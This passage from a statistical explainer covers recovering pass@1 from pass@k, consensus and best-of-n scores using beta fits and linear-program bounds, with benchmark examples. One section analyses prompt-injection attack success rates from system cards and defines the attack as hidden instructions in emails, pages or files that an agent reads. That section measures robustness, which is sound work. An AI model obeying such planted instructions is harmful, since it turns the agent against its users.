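They also ran a simulation with 64 problems, success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 attempts in total. The table converts their mean squared errors for pass@1,000 into typical errors in percentage points.

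| Method | Equal attempts per problem | More attempts at hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Binned beta | 17.4 points | 5.1 points |

This test favours the beta-binomial method because an even spread is a beta distribution. In another simulation, half the problems had a success rate of 30% and half were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. With equal attempts per problem, the method overestimated the score because it treated some of the impossible problems as merely hard. Giving those problems more attempts corrected the error as the budget grew. On the real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of this sampling rule from that of the new fitting method.

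If the true distribution isn't a beta, no amount of data will make the predictions exact. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters converge to those of the best-fitting beta distribution as the number of attempts grows, but they note that this distribution's pass@k may still differ from the true one.

### Beta mixtures

One way to relax the assumption is to combine several beta distributions. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a weighted sum of up to four, choosing the number with a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The average of q^k is then the weighted sum of the products for each component.

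The method was tested on 104 model-benchmark pairs, with 80 recorded trials per task. It predicted pass@60 from a random subset of these trials, and the prediction was compared with the unbiased estimate from all 80. The alternative was a shortcut that puts c/n into the one-task formula. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmarks | Shortcut, 5 trials | Mixture, 5 trials | Shortcut, 40 trials | Mixture, 40 trials |
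|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions, 30 tasks each | 12.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Five more competitions, 30 to 53 tasks each | 8.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3,600 graduate-level questions | 17.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The mixture does much better with five trials per task, especially on the largest benchmark, where thousands of tasks help determine the same few parameters. The estimates remain rough on the AIME 2025 competition, which has only 30 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for pass@60 from five trials averaged 25 points wide there.

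The criterion selected a single beta distribution in 95% of all fits, but this is only weak evidence that success rates follow one, because small samples can't justify extra parameters. On the benchmark with 3,600 questions, which had enough data to show a more complex shape, the criterion selected two or more components in 75% of the fits with at least 35 trials per task.

The number of trials per task also limits how many beta distributions a fitted mixture can include. A mixture of H beta distributions has 3H - 1 parameters, and n trials per task can determine at most n of them. Five trials per task can therefore determine a mixture of at most two, however many tasks there are.

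Tironi and colleagues recommend the unbiased estimator whenever there are at least k trials per task. It was more accurate than the mixture in all their comparisons that met this condition.

### Task differences in agent tests

Milletarì and Kundu avoid choosing a formula for the distribution. They assume that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population in which success rates have some variance τ². With n attempts at each of M tasks, the variance of the measured pass@1 is:

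[τ² + (average of p(1 - p))/n] / M

The first term comes from differences between tasks, and the second from chance in individual attempts. This formula holds for any distribution, but predicting pass@k at other values of k requires a more specific assumption.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 for Qwen-3.8-27b but barely changed pass@20. We can roughly explain why from the published figures by assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution. On the 104 banking support tasks, the standard error of pass@1 was 3.0 points before training and 3.4 after. Multiplying these by the square root of 104 gives the standard deviation of the measured success rates across tasks, about 31 points before training and 35 after.

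The variance of a beta distribution with mean m is m(1 - m)/(α + β + 1). Matching the mean and variance gives α = 0.80 and β = 0.87 before training, and α = 0.59 and β = 0.36 after. The product formula then gives pass@5 and pass@20.

| Banking support | pass@1, measured | pass@5, computed | pass@20, computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.9% | 80% | 93% |
| After training | 62.4% | 84% | 93% |

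The 14.5-point gap at one attempt shrinks to about 5 points at five attempts and disappears at twenty, much as Milletarì and Kundu found across all five business areas. These calculations treat the measured rates as exact. If each rate came from only 20 attempts, correcting for chance would raise the computed scores by one or two points, and the two versions would still be just as close at twenty attempts.

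Although the average was higher after training, the measured success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks and rose on 69.

### From pass@1,000 back to pass@1

Most of these studies use results from a few attempts to predict pass@k at large k. Estimating pass@1 from large-k scores is much harder, because those scores depend mainly on the hardest tasks, while pass@1 depends equally on all tasks.

If a model has at least a 0.7% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has at least a 99.9% chance of solving it once or more in 1,000 attempts. Raising the per-attempt chance from 1% to 90% on half the tasks would therefore raise pass@1 by 44.5 points but barely change pass@1,000.

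Kazdan and colleagues' formula for the best way to divide attempts between tasks shows the same contrast. To estimate pass@k precisely with a simple estimator, the number of attempts at a task with success rate p should be proportional to the square root of p(1 - p)^(2k-1). This is largest when p = 1/(2k), so the most informative tasks have a success rate of about 0.05% for pass@1,000 and 50% for pass@1.

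Even if we assume a beta distribution, pass@1,000 alone doesn't determine pass@1. The two invented distributions below have the same pass@1,000.

| Distribution | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, β = 0.3 | 40.0% | 62.5% | 76.4% | 85.1% | 90.6% |
| α = 0.5, β = 23 | 2.1% | 16.7% | 56.9% | 85.1% | 95.2% |

The first model is nearly 19 times as likely to solve a random task in one attempt. It solves many tasks reliably, but it has more tasks with success rates close to zero than the second model does, so its score rises slowly with more attempts. The second model rarely succeeds on any given attempt, but it catches up at 1,000 attempts and is ahead at 10,000. Without the beta assumption, a pass@1,000 of 85.1% is compatible with any pass@1 from 0.2% to 85.1%.

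Results from a related model might help estimate pass@1. Brown and colleagues found that the pass@k curves of models in the same family had similar shapes on a given benchmark and differed mainly in how many attempts each model needed. If one model consistently needed a tenth as many attempts as another for the same score, its pass@1 would equal the other model's pass@10. Brown and colleagues based their finding on comparing the curves and didn't test it as a way to estimate pass@1.

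A second score from the same model would also help. The two invented distributions differ by 46 points at pass@10, so a reader who knew both pass@10 and pass@1,000 could easily tell the distributions apart.

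## Scores at several values of k: tighter bounds and fitted distributions

Some developers publish pass@k at two or more values of k. If pass@1 isn't among them, a reader can combine the scores to narrow the range of possible pass@1 values, or fit a difficulty distribution to the scores and estimate pass@1 from it. The range holds for any difficulty distribution, provided that attempts are independent and all the scores come from the same settings. The fitted estimate relies on the same assumptions and also depends on which family of distributions the reader chose.

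### What each score fixes

A published P_k fixes the average of q^k over the tasks, called the k-th moment of q, at 1 - P_k. Many difficulty distributions can share the same k-th moment, but each additional moment rules some of them out. Finding distributions that match a finite list of moments is known as the truncated moment problem.

Most pairs of scores are consistent with a range of distributions, but occasionally two moments determine the distribution exactly. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) gives an example in which a large number of coins are each flipped twice and all four sequences of heads and tails are equally common. If heads counts as a success, pass@1 is 50% and pass@2 is 75%. The average of q is then 0.5 and the average of q² is 0.25, so q has zero variance, as in the even benchmark. Every coin must therefore be fair, including those that landed heads twice.

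A developer that makes n attempts at each task can estimate the first n moments. The unbiased estimates of pass@1 to pass@n also determine how many tasks had each number of successes. For example, the share of tasks with no successes is 1 - P_n, and the share with exactly one is n × (P_n - P_(n-1)).

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies how well such counts determine the difficulty distribution without assuming a beta or any other family. The estimate is whichever distribution between 0 and 1 makes the observed counts most likely. Its error is how far the success rates would have to move, on average, to turn it into the true distribution. When the number of attempts per task, t, is small (at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of tasks), the error is of order 1/t, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.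 Adding tasks therefore can't fully make up for having few attempts at each one.

### The linear program

Readers usually have two or three averages instead of the counts. To find the lowest and highest pass@1 that fit them, choose a fine grid of success rates between 0 and 1, and let w_i be the share of tasks with success rate p_i. Then solve:

minimize or maximize: sum of w_i × p_i

subject to: sum of w_i × (1 - p_i)^k = 1 - P_k, for each published k

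sum of w_i = 1, and every w_i ≥ 0

The unknown shares appear only in sums with fixed coefficients, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The grid should be finest near p = 0, where (1 - p)^k changes fastest when k is large. If no shares satisfy the equations, the scores can't all be exact values for the same tasks and settings.

With two scores, P_j and P_k (j < k), the solutions can be found by hand. Each limit comes from a distribution with only two success rates.

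At the lower limit, some tasks are impossible and the rest all have the same success rate. Let x be the chance that an attempt at one of the possible tasks fails:

(1 - x^j) / (1 - x^k) = P_j / P_k

lowest pass@1 = P_k × (1 - x) / (1 - x^k)

At the upper limit, the model always solves some tasks and has the same, usually low, success rate on the others. Let y be the chance of failure on those others:

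y^(k-j) = (1 - P_k) / (1 - P_j)

highest pass@1 = 1 - (1 - P_j) × y^(1-j)

### APPS: several scores at one temperature

Chen and colleagues provide a good test of this method. They used the 12-billion-parameter Codex to sample 1,000 programs for each problem in APPS, which groups its problems by difficulty, and they kept the temperature at 0.6 for every k.

| APPS problems | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
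|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 9.65% | 20.20% | 25.02% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 0.51% | 2.04% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.05% | 3.23% |

Suppose we knew only pass@5 and pass@100 for the introductory problems. Pass@1 could be as low as 2.5%, if Codex has a 12.2% success rate on 20.2% of the problems and can't solve the rest. It could be as high as 9.2%, if Codex always solves 9.1% of the problems and has a 0.13% success rate on the others.

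To see why no other distribution can go lower than 2.5%, consider this inequality, which holds for every p between 0 and 1:

p ≥ 0.336 × (1 - q^5) - 0.039 × (1 - q^100)

The two sides are almost equal at p = 12.2%, and the right side is below p everywhere else except at p = 0, where both are zero. Averaging over the problems gives:

pass@1 ≥ 0.336 × P_5 - 0.039 × P_100 = 2.5%

A similar inequality gives the upper limit:

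pass@1 ≤ 0.0004 + 1.048 × P_5 - 0.048 × P_100 = 9.2%

Both limits rise with pass@5 and fall slightly with pass@100. For a given pass@5, a higher pass@100 means more of the successes come from problems Codex rarely solves, which contribute little to pass@1.

Adding pass@100 narrows the range only a little because its coefficients are small. Pass@5 alone gives a range of 2.0% to 9.65%, and the two scores together give 2.5% to 9.2%. Adding pass@1,000 as a third score lowers the top of the range to 8.9%. A second score at a small k would help much more. For example, if Chen and colleagues had published a pass@2 of 6.5%, combining it with pass@5 would have given a range of 4.0% to 5.4%.

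#### Fitting a beta distribution

A beta distribution has two parameters, so two scores are enough to determine it. For the introductory problems, α = 0.0426 and β = 0.915 reproduce both pass@5 and pass@100. The mean of this distribution is 4.4%, close to the published pass@1 of 4.14%. The same calculation works for the harder problems.

| APPS problems | Range from pass@5 and pass@100 | Beta estimate | Published pass@1 |
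|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 2.5% to 9.2% | 4.4% | 4.14% |
| Interview | 0.11% to 0.45% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| Competition | 0.018% to 0.049% | 0.019% | 0.02% |

The beta estimate is much more accurate than the width of the range would suggest. However, the fit for the introductory problems predicts a pass@1,000 of 27.6%, while the published figure is 25.0%, so the true distribution is not exactly a beta, although the error at k = 1 happens to be small.

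### HumanEval: a poor estimate from the same method

The same model's HumanEval results show that the fit can be far off. Its published pass@10 of 46.81% and pass@100 of 72.31% give a range of 7.2% to 43.2% for pass@1. The fitted beta distribution has α = 0.298 and β = 1.69, which gives an estimate of 15.0%. The published pass@1 is 28.81%, which is inside the range but nearly twice the estimate.

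An error in pass@100 can't explain much of this difference. Chen and colleagues give a slightly lower pass@100, 70.2%, in their abstract, but using it raises the estimate only to 16.6%.

#### Different temperatures

One possible explanation is that the scores come from different temperatures. Chen and colleagues used 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100 when they compared models of different sizes, and they don't give the temperature for the published pass@10. A fit to scores from high temperatures estimates pass@1 at a high temperature, which is probably lower than the published value.

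Codex-S, the version with further training, had a pass@1 of 37.7% at its best temperature but 32.2% at a temperature of 0.8, a difference of 5.5 percentage points. Its pass@10 was 59.5% at 0.8, and its pass@100 was 77.5%.

| Model | pass@10 | pass@100 | Range for pass@1 | Beta estimate | Published pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B | 46.81% | 72.31% | 7.2% to 43.2% | 15.0% | 28.81% |
| Codex-S | 59.5% | 77.5% | 10.5% to 57.0% | 30.4% | 32.2% at temperature 0.8 |

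For Codex-S, the estimate is within two points of the pass@1 at temperature 0.8. This supports the temperature explanation, but Chen and colleagues report the sampling temperature inconsistently. One figure caption gives 0.8 for the 77.5% as well, while the main text gives 1 for pass@100.

To explain the whole gap, the higher temperature would also have to lower Codex-12B's pass@1 by about 14 points, compared with 5.5 points for Codex-S. The drop could be smaller if the published pass@10 came from a lower temperature than the pass@100. For example, if pass@10 at the higher temperature were 52%, the fit would give a pass@1 of 23%. But the higher temperature is unlikely to raise pass@10 at least five points above the published score if Chen and colleagues chose the best temperature for k = 10.

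#### A distribution that isn't a beta

The other explanation is that Codex-12B's success rates don't follow a beta distribution. A simple distribution with three groups of problems reproduces all three published scores without any change of temperature:

| Share of problems | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| 26.2% | 100% |
| 46.3% | 5.7% |
| 27.6% | 0% |

Real success rates wouldn't fall into three neat groups, but the example shows that a single distribution can produce these scores. We therefore can't tell from the scores alone how much of the error comes from temperature and how much from the beta assumption.

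A confidence interval around a fitted value doesn't account for error from choosing the wrong family of distributions, which could be most of the error for Codex-12B. Tironi and colleagues derive 95% intervals for metrics computed from their fitted beta mixtures, but these intervals cover only sampling error. They assume that the model is correct and treat the chosen number of components as fixed.

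#### Which bounds survive a change of temperature

The pass@1 range calculated from a single pass@k score still holds when a developer picks the best temperature separately for pass@1 and pass@k. When the range is calculated from two scores, only its lower limit still holds.

The lower limit on pass@1 still holds if a developer chooses the best temperature separately for pass@1, pass@5 and pass@100 from the same candidates. The limit has the form a × P_5 - b × P_100, where a and b are positive. At the best temperature for pass@5, pass@100 is at most the published score, so using the published score can only lower the limit. The published pass@1 is at least as high as pass@1 at that temperature, so the limit holds for it too.

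The upper limit also subtracts a multiple of pass@100. If pass@100 is higher than it would be at the best temperature for pass@1, the formula subtracts too much and the limit can be too low.

For example, suppose that at a low temperature a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while at a high temperature it has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The low temperature gives the best pass@1 and pass@5, both 50%, and the high temperature gives the best pass@100, 99.997%. Combining the best pass@5 and pass@100 puts pass@1 between 12.9% and 24.3%, which excludes the actual best of 50%. Using pass@5 alone gives a range of 12.9% to 50%, which includes it.

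The linear program still has a solution in this case, because some distribution matches both scores, so solving it doesn't reveal a difference in temperature. If a reader suspects that the temperatures differ, it is safer to take the upper limit from a single score.

### Prompt injection at 1, 10 and 15 attempts

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. An attempt counts as a success when the attack works, so a lower score is better for the model's developer.

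Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organized a public competition in which people wrote such attacks against AI agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, built a benchmark on this work and its later competitions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on this benchmark for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, with the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. We can hide the one-attempt rate and try to recover it from the other two.

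For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 3.6% within 10 attempts and 4.8% within 15. The program gives a range of 0.45% to 1.40% for one attempt. The published one-attempt rate is 0.4%, just below that range. Rounding explains the gap, since each published rate could be off by up to 0.05 percentage points.

To allow for rounding, replace each equation in the program with two inequalities:

1 - P_k - e_k ≤ sum of w_i × (1 - p_i)^k ≤ 1 - P_k + e_k

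Here e_k is half of the last published digit, or 0.05 percentage points in this case.

| Model | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts | Range, ignoring rounding | Range, allowing for rounding | Beta estimate | Published rate for 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.08% to 0.16% | 0.07% to 0.39% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.6% | 4.8% | 0.45% to 1.40% | 0.42% to 1.64% | 0.48% | 0.4% |
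| Claude Fable 5 | 4.9% | 6.5% | 0.62% to 1.95% | 0.59% to 2.19% | 0.66% | 0.6% |

Allowing for rounding hardly matters for Fable 5, but it more than doubles the upper limit for Fable 5.1. This limit depends on how much the rate rises between 10 and 15 attempts. For Fable 5.1, the published increase is 0.3 points, but the true increase could be as small as 0.2.

All three published rates are near the bottom of their ranges, which suggests that the attacks rarely succeeded even in the scenarios where the models were vulnerable. At the lower limit for Opus 5, for instance, attacks would succeed about 5% of the time in 9% of the scenarios and never in the others.

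#### Sampling error

We can include sampling error in the program the same way as rounding, with a larger e_k. To get 95% confidence with two scores, we can use a 97.5% confidence interval for each. For Codex-12B on HumanEval, with 200 samples per problem, this widens the range from 7.2–43.2% to at most about 6–46%.

Sampling error matters more for the prompt-injection rates because successes are rare. Anthropic counted five successful attacks in 7,124 runs of Fable 5.1, an average of 0.07%. If the runs were independent, a 95% interval for that average would be 0.02% to 0.16%. The rates for 10 and 15 attempts depend on the same few successes, so they don't provide independent evidence about how vulnerable the model is.

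#### Repeated and different attacks

Successive attempts on this benchmark can use different attacks. Each scenario has about 49 attacks on average, and Fable 5.1 faced each one roughly four times. We can treat a scenario as a task whose success rate p is the chance that an attack chosen at random from its pool succeeds. The pass@k formula then describes an attacker who picks each attack independently at random.

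An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it k times would do no better on average, and usually worse, than one who picks a new random attack each time. Within a scenario, let q be the failure rate of an attack. All k attempts fail with probability equal to the average of q^k if the attacker repeats one attack, and (average of q)^k if the attacker picks a new one each time. By Jensen's inequality, the first probability is at least as large as the second.

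At least one of 15 random attacks on Opus 5 succeeds 4.8% of the time. If every attack either always worked or never worked, repeating one attack chosen at random 15 times would succeed 0.4% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The true figure for a repeated attack lies between 0.4% and 4.8%, but the published rates aren't enough to determine where.

The rates also describe each model together with some of its safeguards. In 23% of the Fable 5.1 runs, a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the resulting rate is for the combined system. This doesn't affect the calculation.

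#### Estimates for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested its own models on 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions. The text of its GPT-6 Astra card reports success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates for 1 and 10 attempts appear only in a chart. The 15-attempt rates alone put the one-attempt rate between 0.6% and 8.5% for Astra and between 2.1% and 27.0% for Sol.

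Results for other models suggest where in these ranges the true rates might be. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 includes results from an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The last column below gives the number of attempts that would produce the same 15-attempt rate if all scenarios were equally vulnerable.

| Model, earlier benchmark | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Equivalent attempts |
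|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 7 |

On the newer benchmark, the same calculation gives about 11 for Fable 5 and 12 for Opus 5. If Astra's number is also between 7 and 12, its one-attempt rate is between 0.7% and 1.3%. For Sol on the newer benchmark, the estimate is 2.6% to 4.4%. These ranges are much narrower than the guaranteed ones, but they are based on the assumption that vulnerability varies across scenarios about as much for OpenAI's models as for the others.

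Combining Sol's 3.1% from the earlier benchmark with its 27.0% from the newer one would be a mistake. Its 15-attempt rate on the earlier version was 20.0%, not 27.0%, so the attacks, scenarios or test conditions changed enough to affect the score. The program would still find distributions that match both numbers, even though the numbers come from different tests.

#### When developers publish the rate per attempt

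Some prompt-injection tests need no conversion because they also report the success rate per attempt. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a browser test with 10 different attacks for each of 389 scenarios. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 18.8% of scenarios and in 6.4% of attempts. The first figure alone would have given a per-attempt range of 2.1% to 18.8%, if the attempts were independent. They may not have been, because the attacker could adapt its attacks.

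## Best-of-n scores when the answer is chosen without the grader

A best-of-n score depends on how the answer is chosen as well as on the model. On HumanEval, Codex-S scored 37.7% with one sample. With 100 samples, it scored 44.5% when Chen and colleagues chose by mean log-probability per token and 77.5% (the pass@100) when they used the unit tests to choose.

### From a best-of-n score to pass@1

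Write B for the best-of-n score, which cannot exceed pass@n for the same samples. As Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, point out, this holds even if the samples are not independent. A random pick gives pass@1 on average, so if the selector does at least as well as that over the whole benchmark:

pass@1 ≤ B ≤ pass@n

The lower limit on pass@1 comes from the formula for pass@k. It rises with pass@n, so putting the smaller number B in its place gives a weaker limit that still holds for independent samples:

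1 - (1 - B)^(1/n) ≤ pass@1 ≤ B

For Codex-S, this gives a pass@1 between 0.6% and 44.5%. It would be 0.6% if all the problems were equally hard and the selector picked a correct sample whenever there was one, and 44.5% if the selector did no better than chance.

The upper limit on pass@1 depends on what we assume about the selector. The worst possible selector would submit a wrong answer whenever the model produced one, so it would succeed only when all n samples were correct. B is therefore at least the average of p^n, and Jensen's inequality gives pass@1 ≤ B^(1/n). For Codex-S that limit is 99.2%, so it rules out very few values of pass@1.

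The comparison with a random pick must also use the same pool of samples. The 100 samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8, where Codex-S had a pass@1 of 32.2% rather than the published 37.7%. Ranking by mean log-probability therefore improved on a random pick by 12.3 points, rather than the 6.8 points calculated from the published scores.

### Selectors that do worse than a random pick

Chen and colleagues found that ranking samples by total rather than mean log-probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens can only lower the total. Suppose a correct function has 60 tokens that average -0.1, for a total of -6, and a wrong one has 20 tokens that average -0.2, for a total of -4. Ranking by total picks the wrong function, even though its mean is lower.

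Majority voting, also called consensus or self-consistency, can do much worse. It picks the most common answer, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time on every task, voting over many independent samples will almost always pick the wrong answer.

| Samples | Score by vote | pass@n |
|---|---|---|
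| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 92.2% |
| 25 | 15.4% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | about 2% | over 99.9% |

A reader who took the 2% as an upper limit for pass@1 would be wrong by a factor of 20.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove in general that as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. Accuracy on a problem therefore approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Pass@n approaches 100% in both cases, provided the model sometimes finds the right answer. They also measured the effect on existing sets of samples, including the GSM8K data of Brown and colleagues.

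| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | Single sample | Vote | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting raised the average score in all three cases because it gained more on problems where the right answer was the most common than it lost on the others. On MATH-500, the model had a success rate above one half on only 20% of the problems. Voting still scored 45% because, on many other problems, the wrong answers were scattered and the right one got the most votes with less than half the total.

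#### Limits for a vote

The voting rule gives limits that don't require the vote to beat a random pick. Suppose each question has m possible answers. If the right answer wins the vote, it has at least 1/m of the votes. If it loses, another answer has at least as many votes, so the right answer has at most half. Averaging over the questions gives:

B/m ≤ pass@1 ≤ (1 + B)/2

These limits hold for any number of samples and don't require independence. In the 40/60 example with 101 samples, they put pass@1 between 1% and 51%, which includes the true 40%.

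Voting matters for safety tests because a consensus score, unlike pass@k, can understate how often a model succeeds in a single attempt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer's hacking tests as pass@12 and its multiple-choice questions on biological risk as a consensus of 32. A model with the 40/60 pattern would score about 13% by a vote of 32.

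### OpenAI's o1: one sample, a vote and a learned scorer

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME with one sample per problem, 83% with a consensus of 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. The consensus score alone would put pass@1 between 2.8% and 83%, and the re-ranked score alone would put it between 0.3% and 93%. The extra samples lowered the bottom of the range because a perfect selector with 1,000 samples could reach 93% with a model that almost always fails.

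OpenAI also published scores from voting over 64 answers for two other models and for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The gain from voting varied widely.

| Test | Model | pass@1 | Vote of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 points |
| AIME 2024 | o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 points |
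| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | o1-preview | 73.3% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 0.7 points |

The selector and the number of samples are the same in every row, so no standard correction would recover pass@1 from the vote score. On GPQA, o1-preview scores 0.3 points higher than o1 by vote but 4 points lower on a single attempt.

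On the biology questions in GPQA, o1's pass@1 (69.2%) was higher than its vote score (68.4%), which is usually an upper limit on pass@1. This could easily be chance. All three models' biology vote scores are multiples of 1/19, which suggests that there were only 19 questions. If so, the gap is less than a sixth of one question. The measured pass@1 is well within the limits for a four-option vote, which are 17.1% and 84.2%.

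Other selectors have failed by similarly small amounts. Tomihari and Ichikawa had two models generate three or five candidates for each problem in eight benchmarks, and then had each model choose among its own candidates. In three of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the chosen answers scored 0.05 to 0.26 points below the first candidate. Each of those gaps looks like a difference of one problem. The largest gain was 5 points.

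### SWE-bench Verified with parallel attempts

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that human engineers have checked. Hidden tests check whether the model's change to the code, called a patch, solves the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) gives both ordinary and "high compute" scores for two models. For the high compute scores, Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the regression tests visible in the repository, and had an internal scoring model choose from the rest. Anthropic described the same steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ordinary score is an average over 10 trials.

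| Model | Ordinary score | Selected score | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% | 21% |

Anthropic didn't publish the number of attempts (n) for any of these models, so we can't calculate a useful lower limit on pass@1. For Sonnet 4.5, which scored 82.0%, the limit would be 57.6% if n was 2, 19.3% if n was 8, and 2.6% if n was 64.

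Results for earlier models allow a better guess. If selection removed 25% to 27% of Sonnet 4.5's failures, as it did for the Claude 4 models, its pass@1 would be between 75.2% and 76.0%, close to the published 77.2%. The estimate is close because one developer used much the same procedure on similar models. The same approach wouldn't work for the AIME votes, because the share of failures removed ranged from 5% for GPT-4o to 35% for o1.

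The filter can raise the score even without the scoring model. Suppose 70% of attempts succeed, 10% break a visible test and 20% fail only the hidden tests. After the filter, 70 of every 90 remaining patches are correct, so with enough attempts a random pick from them would score 77.8%. Anthropic says it used no information from the hidden tests. But SWE-bench also checks that existing features still work, so visible regression tests can overlap with some of the grader's tests.

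Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation arguably misleading because users couldn't access the system that produced the higher scores. Anthropic's more recent scores on this benchmark are easier to interpret. The 96.0% it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 is a pass@1, averaged over five trials.

#### Three selectors for the same model

*SWE-World* (2026) discloses the number of attempts and compares three selectors on SWE-bench Verified. The same model, SWT-32B, made all the attempts, and it scored 55.0% with one. With eight attempts, a verifier model ranked them and the system submitted the top-ranked one. The paper's own verifier, SWR-32B, predicts a test report for each patch without running the tests.

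| Verifier | Best-of-8 | Range for pass@1 | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym-Verifier-14B | 59.4% | 10.7% to 59.4% | 10% |
| OpenHands-32B-Verifier | 59.6% | 10.7% to 59.6% | 10% |
| SWR-32B | 68.2% | 13.3% to 68.2% | 29% |

All three ranges include 55.0%, but SWR-32B's score is 13.2 points above it and the others are less than 5 points above. n alone was not enough to tell how much of a score came from the selector.

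### Verifiers with known error rates

A developer that publishes a verifier's error rates gives readers much more to work with. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses verifiers that accept a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Suppose the system submits a random choice from the accepted answers, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. The chance that the verifier accepts a given sample is a = pτ + (1 - p)f, and an accepted sample is correct with probability pτ/a. For one task with independent samples and checks, this gives:

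B = (pτ/a) × [1 - (1 - a)^n]

With p = 10%, τ = 90% and f = 10%, B is 43.1% for 10 samples and 50.0% for 100, while pass@100 is over 99.9%. B never goes above 50% because the verifier accepts as many wrong answers as right ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that the verifier's errors matter little when n is small. Accepting wrong answers lowers the score by at most n times the average of f.

The ceiling on B also gives a lower limit for pass@1. Let r be τ/f, the number of times more likely the verifier is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. On any task, B is at most pr/(pr + 1 - p). This is a concave function of p when r is above 1, so Jensen's inequality gives:

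pass@1 ≥ B / [B + r(1 - B)]

The limit holds for any n, as long as the ratio is no higher than r on any task. If r is 9, a score of 82% implies a pass@1 of at least 33.6%, compared with 2.6% from the general formula with 64 samples.

This limit does not apply to a selector that submits the highest-scoring answer, as Anthropic's scoring model does. The winning score tends to rise with more samples, and a correct answer may be far more than r times as likely as a wrong one to score that high.

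### What to check before converting

A report may describe n only indirectly. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports 84.8% on GPQA for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a learned scoring model and "the equivalent compute of 256 independent samples". If n was 256 and the scoring model did at least as well as chance, pass@1 is between 0.7% and 84.8%. If the scoring model used part of that compute, there were fewer samples and the lower limit is higher.

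Some systems select several answers for grading instead of one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose 50 using public test cases, model-written tests, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, the score was 362. Even the random score is closer to a pass@50 with partial credit than to a pass@1.

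A system may also write a new answer after reading its samples. B can then exceed pass@n, and the lower limit no longer holds. In Tomihari and Ichikawa's method, the model repairs its two best candidates and tries a new approach when the verifier finds the first set unreliable. This method solved some programming problems on which every initial candidate was wrong. *HeavySkill* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model reads several parallel attempts and then reasons to a final answer. If a model could solve a problem only by combining two failed attempts, its pass@1 on that problem would be zero regardless of the system's score.

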